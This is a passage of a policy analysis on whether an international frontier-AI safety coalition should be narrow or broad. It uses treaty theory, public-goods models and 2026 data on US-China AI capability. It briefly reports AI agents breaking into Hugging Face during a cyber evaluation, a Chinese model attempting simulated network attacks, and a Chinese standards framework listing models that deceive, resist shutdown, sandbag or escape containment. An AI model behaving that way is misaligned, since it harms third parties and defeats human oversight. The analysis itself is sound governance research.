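In the same work, Koremenos and colleagues proposed general conjectures, including three about membership, on how governments design institutions. Other researchers then compared the conjectures with eight case studies, and Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) reviewed the results in *Rational Design*.

| Conjecture | Reasoning | Results | Direction for frontier AI |
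|---|---|---|---|
| Membership narrows as enforcement problems get worse | Larger groups find it harder to stop members cheating, while a club can reserve benefits for those who contribute | Contradicted, at least with qualifications, in all three cases that addressed it | Narrow for limits on development, broad for sharing basic science |
| Membership narrows as states become less sure what others want | Costly entry conditions deter states that plan to cheat | Strongly supported in two cases | Narrow, unless candidates pay a real entry cost |
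| Membership widens as disputes over who gains get worse | More members dilute rivalry between any two states and make more trades possible | Strongly supported in two cases, and with qualifications in a third | Broad |

The failure of the enforcement conjecture is a problem for supporters of restriction because, of the conjectures, it is the closest to the idea of punishing states by excluding them. Koremenos and colleagues had expected states to restrict membership to keep out those that would not cooperate. They later noted that institutions rarely expel members, as Davis also found. One of the case studies, by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, explains another part of the failure. If German factories pollute a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement that excludes Germany does nothing for the Dutch. The same objection applies to an AI coalition that excludes a state whose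 developers create much of the danger.

The conjecture about uncertain preferences did better, and it describes frontier AI well. When a government that is behind in AI proposes a limit on training, its rivals cannot easily tell whether it is worried about safety or wants time to catch up. Koremenos and colleagues suggest making candidates prove themselves by accepting a burden, because "when the price of membership is too low, membership is not informative." The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, requires candidates to change important domestic laws before they join.

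Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, reaches a similar view from a different argument. Institutions can impose only limited penalties on members that break their commitments, so membership is a weak guarantee of good behaviour. But they can set demanding conditions for entry, and a state's willingness to meet them is some evidence of its intentions. Martin expects existing members to demand more when a candidate would gain a lot from breaking its promises later. By that reasoning, an AI coalition should ask more of a country with leading AI developers than of one without them, such as Luxembourg.

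The similar-approach criterion is a rather poor test of how much a state values the coalition. A state that already has the right law has to change almost nothing to join, so the other members learn little from its application. Passing the law may have been politically difficult, but the state may also have had no frontier developers to object. A state that rewrites its rules in order to join gives much stronger evidence that it values the coalition, but a criterion based only on current similarity would favour the first state.

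The distribution conjecture favours a broader group. A limit on training compute could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect, so the United States and China would each worry about which of them it favoured. With only two parties, one side's relative gain is the other's loss. Adding more countries can reduce this conflict and make trades possible. James Morrow's case study of prisoner-of-war treaties found that broad membership also let states show each other that they accepted the same rules.

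Adding up the three conjectures does not settle who should join, because Koremenos and colleagues consider each cause separately, with everything else held constant, and frontier AI has all of them at once. Their aim is to explain how states behave, though they think the approach can also support policy advice. Their analysis still suggests that sharing secrets and limiting development call for more selective membership than basic research does.

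### Starting small and growing later

A coalition's membership can change over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that large organisations tend to end up with deeper cooperation if they start with a few committed states and admit others later.

In their model, members vote on a single policy. Gilligan gives the example of eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative. If all eleven join at once and decide by simple majority, the sixth state gets its preferred policy because it is in the middle. If only the five most cooperative states join, the third state is in the middle, and the policy is much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept strict rules.

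Downs and his co-authors assumed a two-thirds majority, which helps protect whatever the founders have agreed. Suppose the five founders have adopted the third state's preferred policy and then admit the sixth and seventh states. Loosening the policy would take five of the seven votes, but only four members want it looser. But if the group then admits the next two states, six of its nine members will want a looser policy, which is enough to pass it. Founders that want to keep a strict standard therefore have to care about the order in which others join and whether their preferences have changed.

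European integration is the usual example. Only six states founded the European Community, partly because some others wanted less economic integration. Gilligan offers the GATT as a counterexample. It began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies, and the core members excluded no country for being too protectionist. It nevertheless cut tariffs and developed into the WTO, which covers more of trade and has stronger enforcement.

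Research on more specific kinds of agreement is also divided. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off exists in countries' first trade agreement together, because larger groups have more varied preferences, but they expect it to disappear in follow-up agreements. That would favour starting with a small group. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, which models public goods such as climate change mitigation, instead finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. Short agreements might suit frontier AI, where rules become outdated quickly. But climate mitigation builds up over many years, and a coalition worried about a sudden AI disaster may not have time for several rounds of negotiation.

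### The 2023 case against China

Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit* applied several of these arguments to China. The publication's owner, Air Street Capital, invests in AI companies, so it had a financial interest in how governments regulate them. The argument therefore needs careful checking, but the financial interest is not a reason to dismiss it.

Besides objecting to the purpose of China's AI rules, Air Street Press argued that the Chinese state would not follow the rules it imposed on companies, citing the state's use of AI to repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It also doubted that China would be honest about accidents. Chinese authorities covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for four months and suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19. Air Street Press also said that China was still violating the market-opening commitments it made when it joined the WTO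 in 2001.

Air Street Press also feared that China would change the institution from within. Its main example was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. China has tried to move internet standard-setting to the ITU. According to Air Street Press, China also made company delegates to the ITU take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed. Air Street Press wanted democracies to settle their own aims first.

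China's record on accidents is the biggest worry for a coalition that would depend on early warnings. But excluding China would not make it more open, and might give it even less reason to warn anyone. The ITU example is also a weaker argument for excluding China than it seems, because Air Street Press itself reported that democracies had blocked many of China's efforts there, which they could do because they were members too.

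The argument is much stronger for a body that shares secrets or limits development than for the Bletchley Park summit it was about, where nobody had to accept a strict standard or hand over dangerous test results. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. A writer in the South China Morning Post conceded that this might well be true but still supported inviting China, because the summit was a chance to build consensus on the risks.

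Waiting until democracies had agreed would also have had a drawback. Air Street Press acknowledged that participants in GovAI's workshop expected China to take part more readily if it believed it had a hand in shaping the rules. This is a problem for any plan to start with a small group, because countries that join later have to accept rules the founders wrote.

### Would similar states have done the same anyway?

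States that regulate alike may find it easy to agree because the agreement requires little of them. Downs and colleagues (1996) argued that states mostly choose treaty promises that are easy to keep. The interim arms agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, for example, froze their land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels, and most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. Downs and colleagues were responding to researchers who had found that states usually keep their treaty promises without much threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little.

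The five-state example is open to the same objection, because a stricter agreement is not necessarily a deeper one. If the first three states already enforce level 7 at home, their agreement on level 7 changes nothing. If the other two have no rules, an agreement among all five on level 2 would then be deeper, because it would make those two change their behaviour.

Supporters of restriction can reply that similar states often hold back from adopting rules they all want. Suppose each of the first three prefers level 7 but stays at 5 because it fears losing business to the other two. If they all promise to move to 7, each becomes two points stricter, and their similar preferences make the promise easier to negotiate. This works only if the group includes the competitors they fear. A promise by Japan does little to reassure an American company that worries about a Chinese rival.

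Downs and colleagues saw a possible case for restricted membership. A group limited to states that would seldom need to break the rules could set and enforce a higher standard, and that benefit might outweigh the loss of the other states. But when asked whether governments really have to choose between solving a problem aggressively and building a broad community, they answered, "We do not know." A coalition could at least check whether its agreement was deep by having each member publish, before signing, what it would have to change.

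### Rules agreed between rivals

The history of nuclear exports suggests that states can agree on restrictive rules without sharing a political philosophy. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other nuclear exporters began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they and eight more states published export guidelines. Buyers without nuclear weapons had to accept international inspections and promise not to build nuclear explosives, and suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

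The superpowers were arguably like-minded on this question, since neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. But that similarity was a shared interest in one problem, which governments with opposed ideologies can have. The group was small because few countries could export the technology, so its membership test was closer to one of capability than of similar approach. The United States and China might also share an interest in keeping AI tools for making pathogens away from terrorists, even if they never agree on what a chatbot may say about politics.

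But the suppliers were mainly restricting what other countries could buy, and rivals have had more trouble limiting themselves. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the fleets of the major naval powers. Experts considered the treaty exceptionally ambitious, but Japan systematically broke its rules, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations. The United States also built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, so the less democratic members were not the only ones that cheated.

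The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on much larger cuts to their own weapons, including the elimination of their intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues accept that these agreements seem to have required little enforcement, but are unsure how deep the cuts were. The Soviet political system was disappearing, and its successor might have reduced the arsenal anyway.

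## How risk reaches members from states left outside

A coalition limited to states with similar rules doesn't try to bind other states, even though some rivals have agreed on restraint. However strict the coalition's rules are, a state outside it can endanger its members. The outside state's AI systems can cause harm across borders, its companies can put enough pressure on members' companies that members relax their own rules, and it can host development that members have restricted. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, but its effectiveness depends on whether it covers the actors and activities behind each hazard.

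### Harm that crosses borders

According to the evaluation group METR, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The agents broke in over the internet, so AI laws in Hugging Face's country could have prevented this only if they also applied to OpenAI. A similar accident could start in a state outside a coalition and damage a hospital or a power company inside it.

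Misuse can reach members in the same way. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, jointly evaluated it in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

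Many of AI's harms stay mostly within the state where the system is used. A biased hiring system in a state outside the coalition mostly hurts job applicants there, so members can regulate their own hiring systems well without that state's participation.

### Competitive pressure and relocation

Competition from a state outside the coalition can weaken members' rules, even if that state never has an accident. If members require three months of testing before a company releases a new model, their companies lose three months to competitors abroad, and their generals worry about falling behind. Both groups then ask the government to shorten the tests. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, cites the worry that an AI "arms race" will lead governments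 and companies to cut corners on safety.

American politics in 2026 seems to provide an example. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted calls for stronger AI regulation by claiming that tighter rules could let China overtake the United States. In the same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development for safety reasons. He wanted the United States to slow China's progress too, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales, but added that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

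It is hard to tell how much competition from China shapes American policy. According to Camp and Bachman, Vice President Vance also argued in 2025 that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development, which would be a reason to avoid it even without Chinese competition. A government that already dislikes regulation may find China a convenient argument, and it might not regulate even if China joined the coalition. The commercial pressure is also smaller than the political debate suggests. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research organisation Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of them charge very little, though, so they may take more customers than their revenue implies.

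How long members can spend on testing without losing their lead depends on how far behind outsiders are. If outsiders are eight months behind, members can test for three months and still be ahead, but if the gap is only one month, outsiders would overtake them during the same tests.

A company could avoid the tests altogether by relocating. It could train its model in a state with no rules, release it from there or move its headquarters there. There is some indirect evidence that this is practical. According to Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling, US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on its use and checks against sanctions lists. These customers want chips and are not necessarily avoiding safety rules, but the arrangement shows that a developer and its data centre can be in different countries. A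 coalition that regulated only the data centres on its territory would miss companies from member states that trained their models abroad.

Developers could release a finished model from another country much more easily than they could move their largest training runs, because few places have enough chips and electricity for those runs. Relocation is therefore probably a bigger problem for rules about release than for limits on training.

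### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Protection from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because one country's safety doesn't use up another's and nobody can keep a country from benefiting. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that, as is usual with public goods, a country or company that benefits from others' safety measures has less reason to pay for its own.

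How much damage one reluctant state can do depends on how states' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how much of a public good everyone gets. The amount is the total of all contributions under summation, the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and the largest under the best-shot rule. If three states contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort, everyone gets 9 units under summation, 1 under weakest-link and 5 under best-shot. If the third state stops contributing, the results are 8, 0 and 5.

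The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which Anomaly (2009) summarised in a *Book Review*. The last column of the table extends them to frontier AI.

| How efforts combine | Barrett's example | Example in frontier AI | Effect of leaving a state out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Protecting the ozone layer | Lowering the chance of an accident at each developer | Depends on the state's share of the danger |
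| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Keeping a model that can help make a pathogen off the internet | One state can undo everyone's work |
| Best shot | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a reliable way to control very capable models | Small, if the members can do the research |

Loss of control is hard to classify as either a cumulative risk or one set by the least safe developer. Each developer adds some chance of it, which suggests that the risk is cumulative. But if a single uncontrolled system could do worldwide damage, safety at nine developers would do little to protect anyone from a failure at the tenth.

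A narrow coalition facing a weakest-link problem has some reason for hope, because Hirshleifer found that people contribute closer to the ideal amount under this rule than under summation. Nobody can leave the work to others, since any state that does less lowers the result for everyone, including itself. However, in the laboratory experiment reported in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), participants contributed towards a target without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty did particular damage under the weakest-link rule, because others could not make up for one person's low contribution. Frontier AI seems closer to the experiment than to the simple theory, since nobody knows how much safety is enough. A state that profits from spreading its models may also want a different target from everyone else.

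Best-shot goods suit a small group much better. Ho and colleagues proposed an international AI safety research project, which they expected risk-conscious actors such as the American and British governments and leading AI companies to start. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, while members could own or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions. China would benefit from the findings without joining, and members would be safer if Chinese developers used them.

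However, Hirshleifer found that people are most likely to undersupply best-shot goods, since each can wait for somebody else to do the work. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety research also makes models more capable, so governments may hesitate to publish it. Even published research helps only where developers adopt it, so the reluctant state matters again.

Barrett's account of climate policy shows how a narrow agreement can fail when the result depends on countries' combined efforts. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only the 38 wealthiest countries. According to Barrett, this gave more than 150 others a reason to free-ride and failed to reassure the wealthy countries that their own cuts would solve the problem. Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete, because cutting greenhouse gases was also far more expensive than replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone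 layer. An AI coalition would need to know how much of the danger it covered and how much its rules cost.

### An invented example with two states

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice between a strict narrow deal and a weak broad one. States A and B are equally advanced, and without rules each has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Strict rules cut a state's chance to 0.5 percent, and weak rules to 1.2 percent. A would accept strict rules, but B would accept only weak ones.

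If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

total = 1 − (1 − A's risk) × (1 − B's risk)

| Arrangement | A's risk | B's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2% | 2% | 3.96% |
| Strict rules in A only | 0.5% | 2% | 2.49% |
| Weak rules in both | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.39% |

The weak deal is slightly safer, even for A's citizens, because the strict deal does nothing to reduce the risk from B. But if B's negotiators weakened the rules until each state had a risk of about 1.25 percent, the two deals would be equally safe. At 1.3 percent each, the total risk would be 2.58 percent, and A would be safer adopting strict rules alone.

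Now suppose B is much less dangerous, with an initial risk of 0.4 percent. Weak rules cut that risk by the same proportion as before, to 0.24 percent.

| Arrangement | A's risk | B's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2% | 0.4% | 2.39% |
| Strict rules in A only | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.90% |
| Weak rules in both | 1.2% | 0.24% | 1.44% |

Weakening the rules to bring B in would be a bad mistake here, because A produces most of the danger and so the strictness of the rules in A matters most.

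Strict rules remove 75 percent of the risk in the states they cover, while weak rules remove 40 percent everywhere. As a quick estimate, the narrow deal therefore removes more risk if its members account for more than about 53 percent (40 divided by 75) of the original risk. A accounts for 50 percent in the first case and about 83 percent in the second, so the narrow deal is better only in the second.

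The estimate depends on how much of the risk the rules cover and how much they reduce it, not on the number of members. If ten countries with no frontier developers adopted A's strict rules in the first case, the narrow deal would have eleven members and the total would still be 2.49 percent.

The risks in the two states may not be independent, since developers in both use similar methods and their systems might fail in the same circumstances. If the catastrophes overlap as much as possible, the total risk equals the larger of the two risks. The ranking of the deals stays the same. The weak deal has the lower total risk in the first case, at 1.2 percent compared with 2 percent, and the strict deal has the lower total risk in the second, at 0.5 percent compared with 1.2 percent.

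The assumption that A's rules have no effect on B is more doubtful. If strict rules in A push development into B, or if B sees a chance to overtake A and speeds up, B's risk will rise. In the second case, B's risk would have to more than double, from 0.4 to about 0.94 percent, before the two deals were equally good. B might also copy A's safety methods and become less dangerous.

### Where frontier AI is in late 2026

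A coalition's actual coverage of AI risk is hard to measure because nobody knows how much risk each country contributes. The usual proxies are where the best models and computing power are located.

Frontier AI models and computing power are both mostly in the United States. American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to early 2026, according to Epoch AI's combined index of test results. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, and about 18 percent everywhere else.

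Other measures support the same conclusion. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though this count ignores their size. Comparing two very large sites, Epoch AI found that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

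Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Sources disagree more about how far Chinese models trail. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring, and in July it also placed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, behind the leading American models. Kimi K3, released in July, seemed much closer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular text ranking while costing 40 percent less. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model, since Fable 5 had replaced it as the flagship in June.

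The cybersecurity tests gave a less dramatic result. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 of the simulated attack on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. On another test, with 41 software flaws, the American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. These results are more useful to a coalition worried about dangerous capabilities than a ranking of general text answers.

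By autumn, newspaper accounts of the gap differed widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another). Both could be right, because when the best models score close together, a 3 percent difference can still take many months to close. On this evidence, a lag of roughly four to nine months seems reasonable, though tests of released models cannot show what companies have not released.

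China also has many strong AI developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with dozens of Chinese companies that take turns near the top. Private agreements between companies are therefore a poor substitute for the Chinese government's membership, because a promise from Moonshot would not bind DeepSeek, Z.ai or whichever company leads next year.

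### What downloadable models do to coverage

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers and lets customers use it over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable hardware can run the open-weight model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, which no government can reliably recall.

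*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, found that most Chinese developers publish their weights. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, the model family from China's Alibaba, on Hugging Face alone. Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of the model's release.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If that gap persists, a coalition that stops its own companies from releasing a dangerous capability may have only a few months before people can download a model with a similar one.

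A map of developers or data centres overstates how much of the risk of misuse a coalition covers. A coalition with 90 percent of the world's computing power could still leave its members exposed to the misuse of one capable model that an outsider published. The map is a better guide to the risk of accidents during training, because that risk depends on who is training what, and where.

Membership alone would not close this gap. Americans publish open-weight models too, and in September 2026 the US Treasury secretary said the country needed more of them to counter China. A coalition of like-minded states that let its own companies publish dangerous weights would create the same problem itself. The coalition would need a common rule on publication, and the rule would do little good unless China accepted it too. That would be hard for China, whose AI industry has relied on open models to win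 users abroad.

### Would most of the frontier be enough?

Supporters of a narrow coalition can reply that it doesn't need to cover everything. If danger were proportional to computing power, the United States alone would account for well over 53 percent of it, the share that made strict rules the better choice in the invented example. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a few governments could reach most of it through a few firms.

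Blomquist and colleagues give another reason this could work. Some states may gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do, which economists call a "privileged group". A country with a great deal to lose from an AI catastrophe might therefore adopt strict safety rules even if others did not. The researchers add that great powers acting separately may still encourage racing.

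If American companies held back a dangerous model, developers in other countries could also progress more slowly, because they would have less to copy. Chinese developers have learned from American models, and the US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract those models' capabilities. How much holding back a model would slow China is uncertain, since its developers also do plenty of original work.

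But all of this depends on the United States being a member. A strict coalition built on the European approach to regulation would exclude it, and so would cover no frontier models and only a small part of the computing power. The reply is a much better argument for a coalition built around the United States, whatever regulatory approach that requires, than for the similar-approach criterion.

Danger may not be proportional to computing power, since a developer with fewer chips and weaker safeguards could be more dangerous than a richer and more careful one. If Chinese models are seven months behind, a coalition that covers every model with some dangerous capability today may not do so next year. The coalition can use its lead to prepare defences and negotiate, but after that it still has to deal with the state it left out.

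### Would China regulate anyway?

Excluding China would be much less dangerous if China made its own AI safe without any agreement. It has obvious reasons to do so, since an AI system that escaped human control in Shanghai would endanger China first, and the Chinese government is strongly averse to losing control.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many encouraging official statements. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September, TC260, the Chinese body that sets cybersecurity and AI standards, published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. The framework lists deception and disobedience by models among the risks, and covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of containment. In February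 2025, China founded its own AI safety institute, whose leaders include prominent scientists worried about superhuman AI.

China's mandatory security assessments are also evidence that the government is willing to restrain its companies when it cares about the result.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that advocates international limits on AI, compiled the statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, not to test whether Chinese developers follow the advice. Several of the quotations come from individual scientists who cannot commit their government, and others come from speeches to foreign audiences. A standards body's description of a danger also does not show that an inspector would stop a training run because of it.

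Kimi K3 is evidence against relying on China's own rules. Moonshot released it the day before Xi's speech, and in a preliminary evaluation its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. This was only one evaluation of one model, and it cannot show that American safeguards are better, because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. But it suggests that whatever checks Kimi K3 went through in China did not solve this problem. That would not be surprising, because Chinese pre-release checks concentrate on what a service tells the public.

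The speech and the model may conflict less than they seem to. The Chinese government has stronger reasons to prevent an accident that would hurt its own people than to prevent foreigners from misusing a Chinese model against other foreigners. Publishing weights brings Chinese companies users and influence abroad, while much of the damage from misuse would occur outside China. The United States has similar incentives with its own open models.

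A coalition without China would therefore have more reason to trust China's self-interest to limit the risk of losing control of AI than to limit the risks from downloadable models. It would still want to check, but without access to Chinese developers' internal tests, it would usually have to wait until a model was public, as the British and American testers did with Kimi K3.

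## How members can induce outsiders to comply or join

A coalition can try to influence what outsiders release by offering benefits only to members or by penalizing states that stay out. If this works, a few states with similar rules could eventually cover much more of the risk than they do at the start. This is the main reply to the objection that a narrow coalition leaves too much of the risk uncovered.

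### When joining pays

A state gains from joining if:

benefits reserved for members + penalty for staying out > cost of complying + value of the best alternative

The benefits might include advanced models, test results or money to set up a regulator, but not protection from a global catastrophe, which members cannot withhold. The penalty is what the state loses when members stop trading certain goods with it. Complying takes money and time, and may require giving up a military or commercial advantage. The best alternative is whatever the state can get only by staying outside, such as a rival's chips to replace the ones that members withhold.

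Suppose a state values the members' models and test results at $4 billion a year, and would lose $7 billion a year if members cut off its chip supply. Complying would cost it $8 billion a year. If it stayed out, it could recover $1 billion of the loss by smuggling chips. Joining would leave it $4 billion a year worse off and staying out would leave it $6 billion worse off, so it should join. But if another country offers chips that make up for $5 billion of the loss, it should stay out.

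| Situation ($ billion a year) | Benefits | Penalty | Cost | Alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival supplier | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | Join (11 against 9) |
| Rival sells chips | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Stay out (11 against 13) |
| Rival sells chips, members add $3 billion in aid | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Join (14 against 13) |

In this example, any alternative worth more than $3 billion reverses the result, even if the rival's chips are worse than the members' chips. Members can respond with more aid, as in the last row, or with weaker rules that cost less to follow, which would make the agreement shallower.

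An outsider may also comply without joining. If members buy AI products only from companies that meet the coalition's standards, a foreign company may meet those standards to keep its customers, even if its government opposes the coalition.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used a model of the world economy to examine how large a penalty would have to be to make countries join a climate agreement. Club members adopt a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Each of the model's 15 regions joins only if joining makes it better off, counting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects on trade. The club is stable if no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

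Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Effect of tariffs |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2 to 3 percent |
| $50 | A 5 percent tariff secures more than 90 percent of the possible gains, though two regions still stay out at 6 percent |
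| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

In one example, the carbon price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined the club. Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside it. It would spend an extra $11.6 billion on cutting emissions but avoid only an extra $3.4 billion of climate damage, because it would benefit from the other members' cuts either way. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside, because it would also avoid $15.6 billion of losses from the members' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside.

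The poor results at a carbon price of $100 are the most useful for AI regulation. Raising the carbon price steeply increases the cost of complying but doesn't change the penalty for staying out. At medium tariffs, so few regions joined the $100 club that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than with the $50 club. Similarly, a penalty large enough to persuade a state to test its models before release may be much too small to persuade it to stop training them.

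The club also did not require members to have similar laws. A member could use a carbon tax, tradable emission permits or both, as long as the carbon price was high enough. The AI equivalent would admit any state that met a safety standard, however it did so.

AI penalties would probably work less well than the tariffs in Nordhaus's model. In the model, a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, so they have no reason to stop. A country that withholds chips loses sales, and its chipmakers will lobby against the policy. Nordhaus also assumed that new trade rules would prohibit retaliation. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers around the world need for magnets. Nordhaus also left out sudden catastrophes, which he thought would raise different questions for a club's design.

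### Ozone and banking

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalised outsiders through trade. To ensure substantial coverage, its founders required at least eleven parties, which together used two-thirds of these chemicals worldwide, to ratify it before it took effect. Parties then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, and later also had to stop exporting the chemicals to them and importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these bans without joining if the parties agreed that it met the same limits and it reported its data.

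China and India could make the chemicals themselves, which weakened the threat of trade limits, and both refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help poorer countries, which also had ten extra years to comply. The fund's first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. Because the parties offered aid and extra time alongside the trade limits, nobody can say how much the limits achieved alone. Substitutes for the chemicals were also fairly cheap, whereas strict limits on frontier AI might be very expensive for a leading developer.

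The Basel Committee's banking rules spread without a treaty. Central bankers from a small group of rich countries set up the committee in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. In 1988 its members, by then from twelve countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. The committee could not impose this standard on any country, but more than 100 eventually adopted it.

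Countries outside the Basel Committee adopted its banking standard largely because their banks wanted to borrow and do business in the members' financial centres, where investors treated the standard as a sign of soundness. Some members added legal pressure. Under a 1991 American law, a foreign bank generally had to show that regulators at home supervised its whole business before it could open a branch in the United States. The committee admitted more countries in 2009, including China.

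A narrow group can write rules that outsiders adopt, but the Basel group controlled markets that foreign banks could hardly do without. Some governments also adopted the capital rule only superficially, copying it into law and then letting weak banks understate their bad loans. An AI coalition could easily have the same problem with safety tests.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a system for AI based partly on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping safety. It would work as follows:

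1. Governments agree on minimum standards, and a new International AI Organization works out the details with national regulators.
2. Each government puts the standards into its own law. One option is to require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
3. The organisation checks that a government has adopted the standards and can enforce them. It then certifies the country, not individual companies or models.
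4. Certified countries refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified country went into them.
5. They also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. As an option, a country has to apply these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The optional rule is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that each country would rather let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under the rule, a country that kept trading with the violator would also lose access to certified markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would be harder to launch. If a country with a major market left, others might drop the rule too, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

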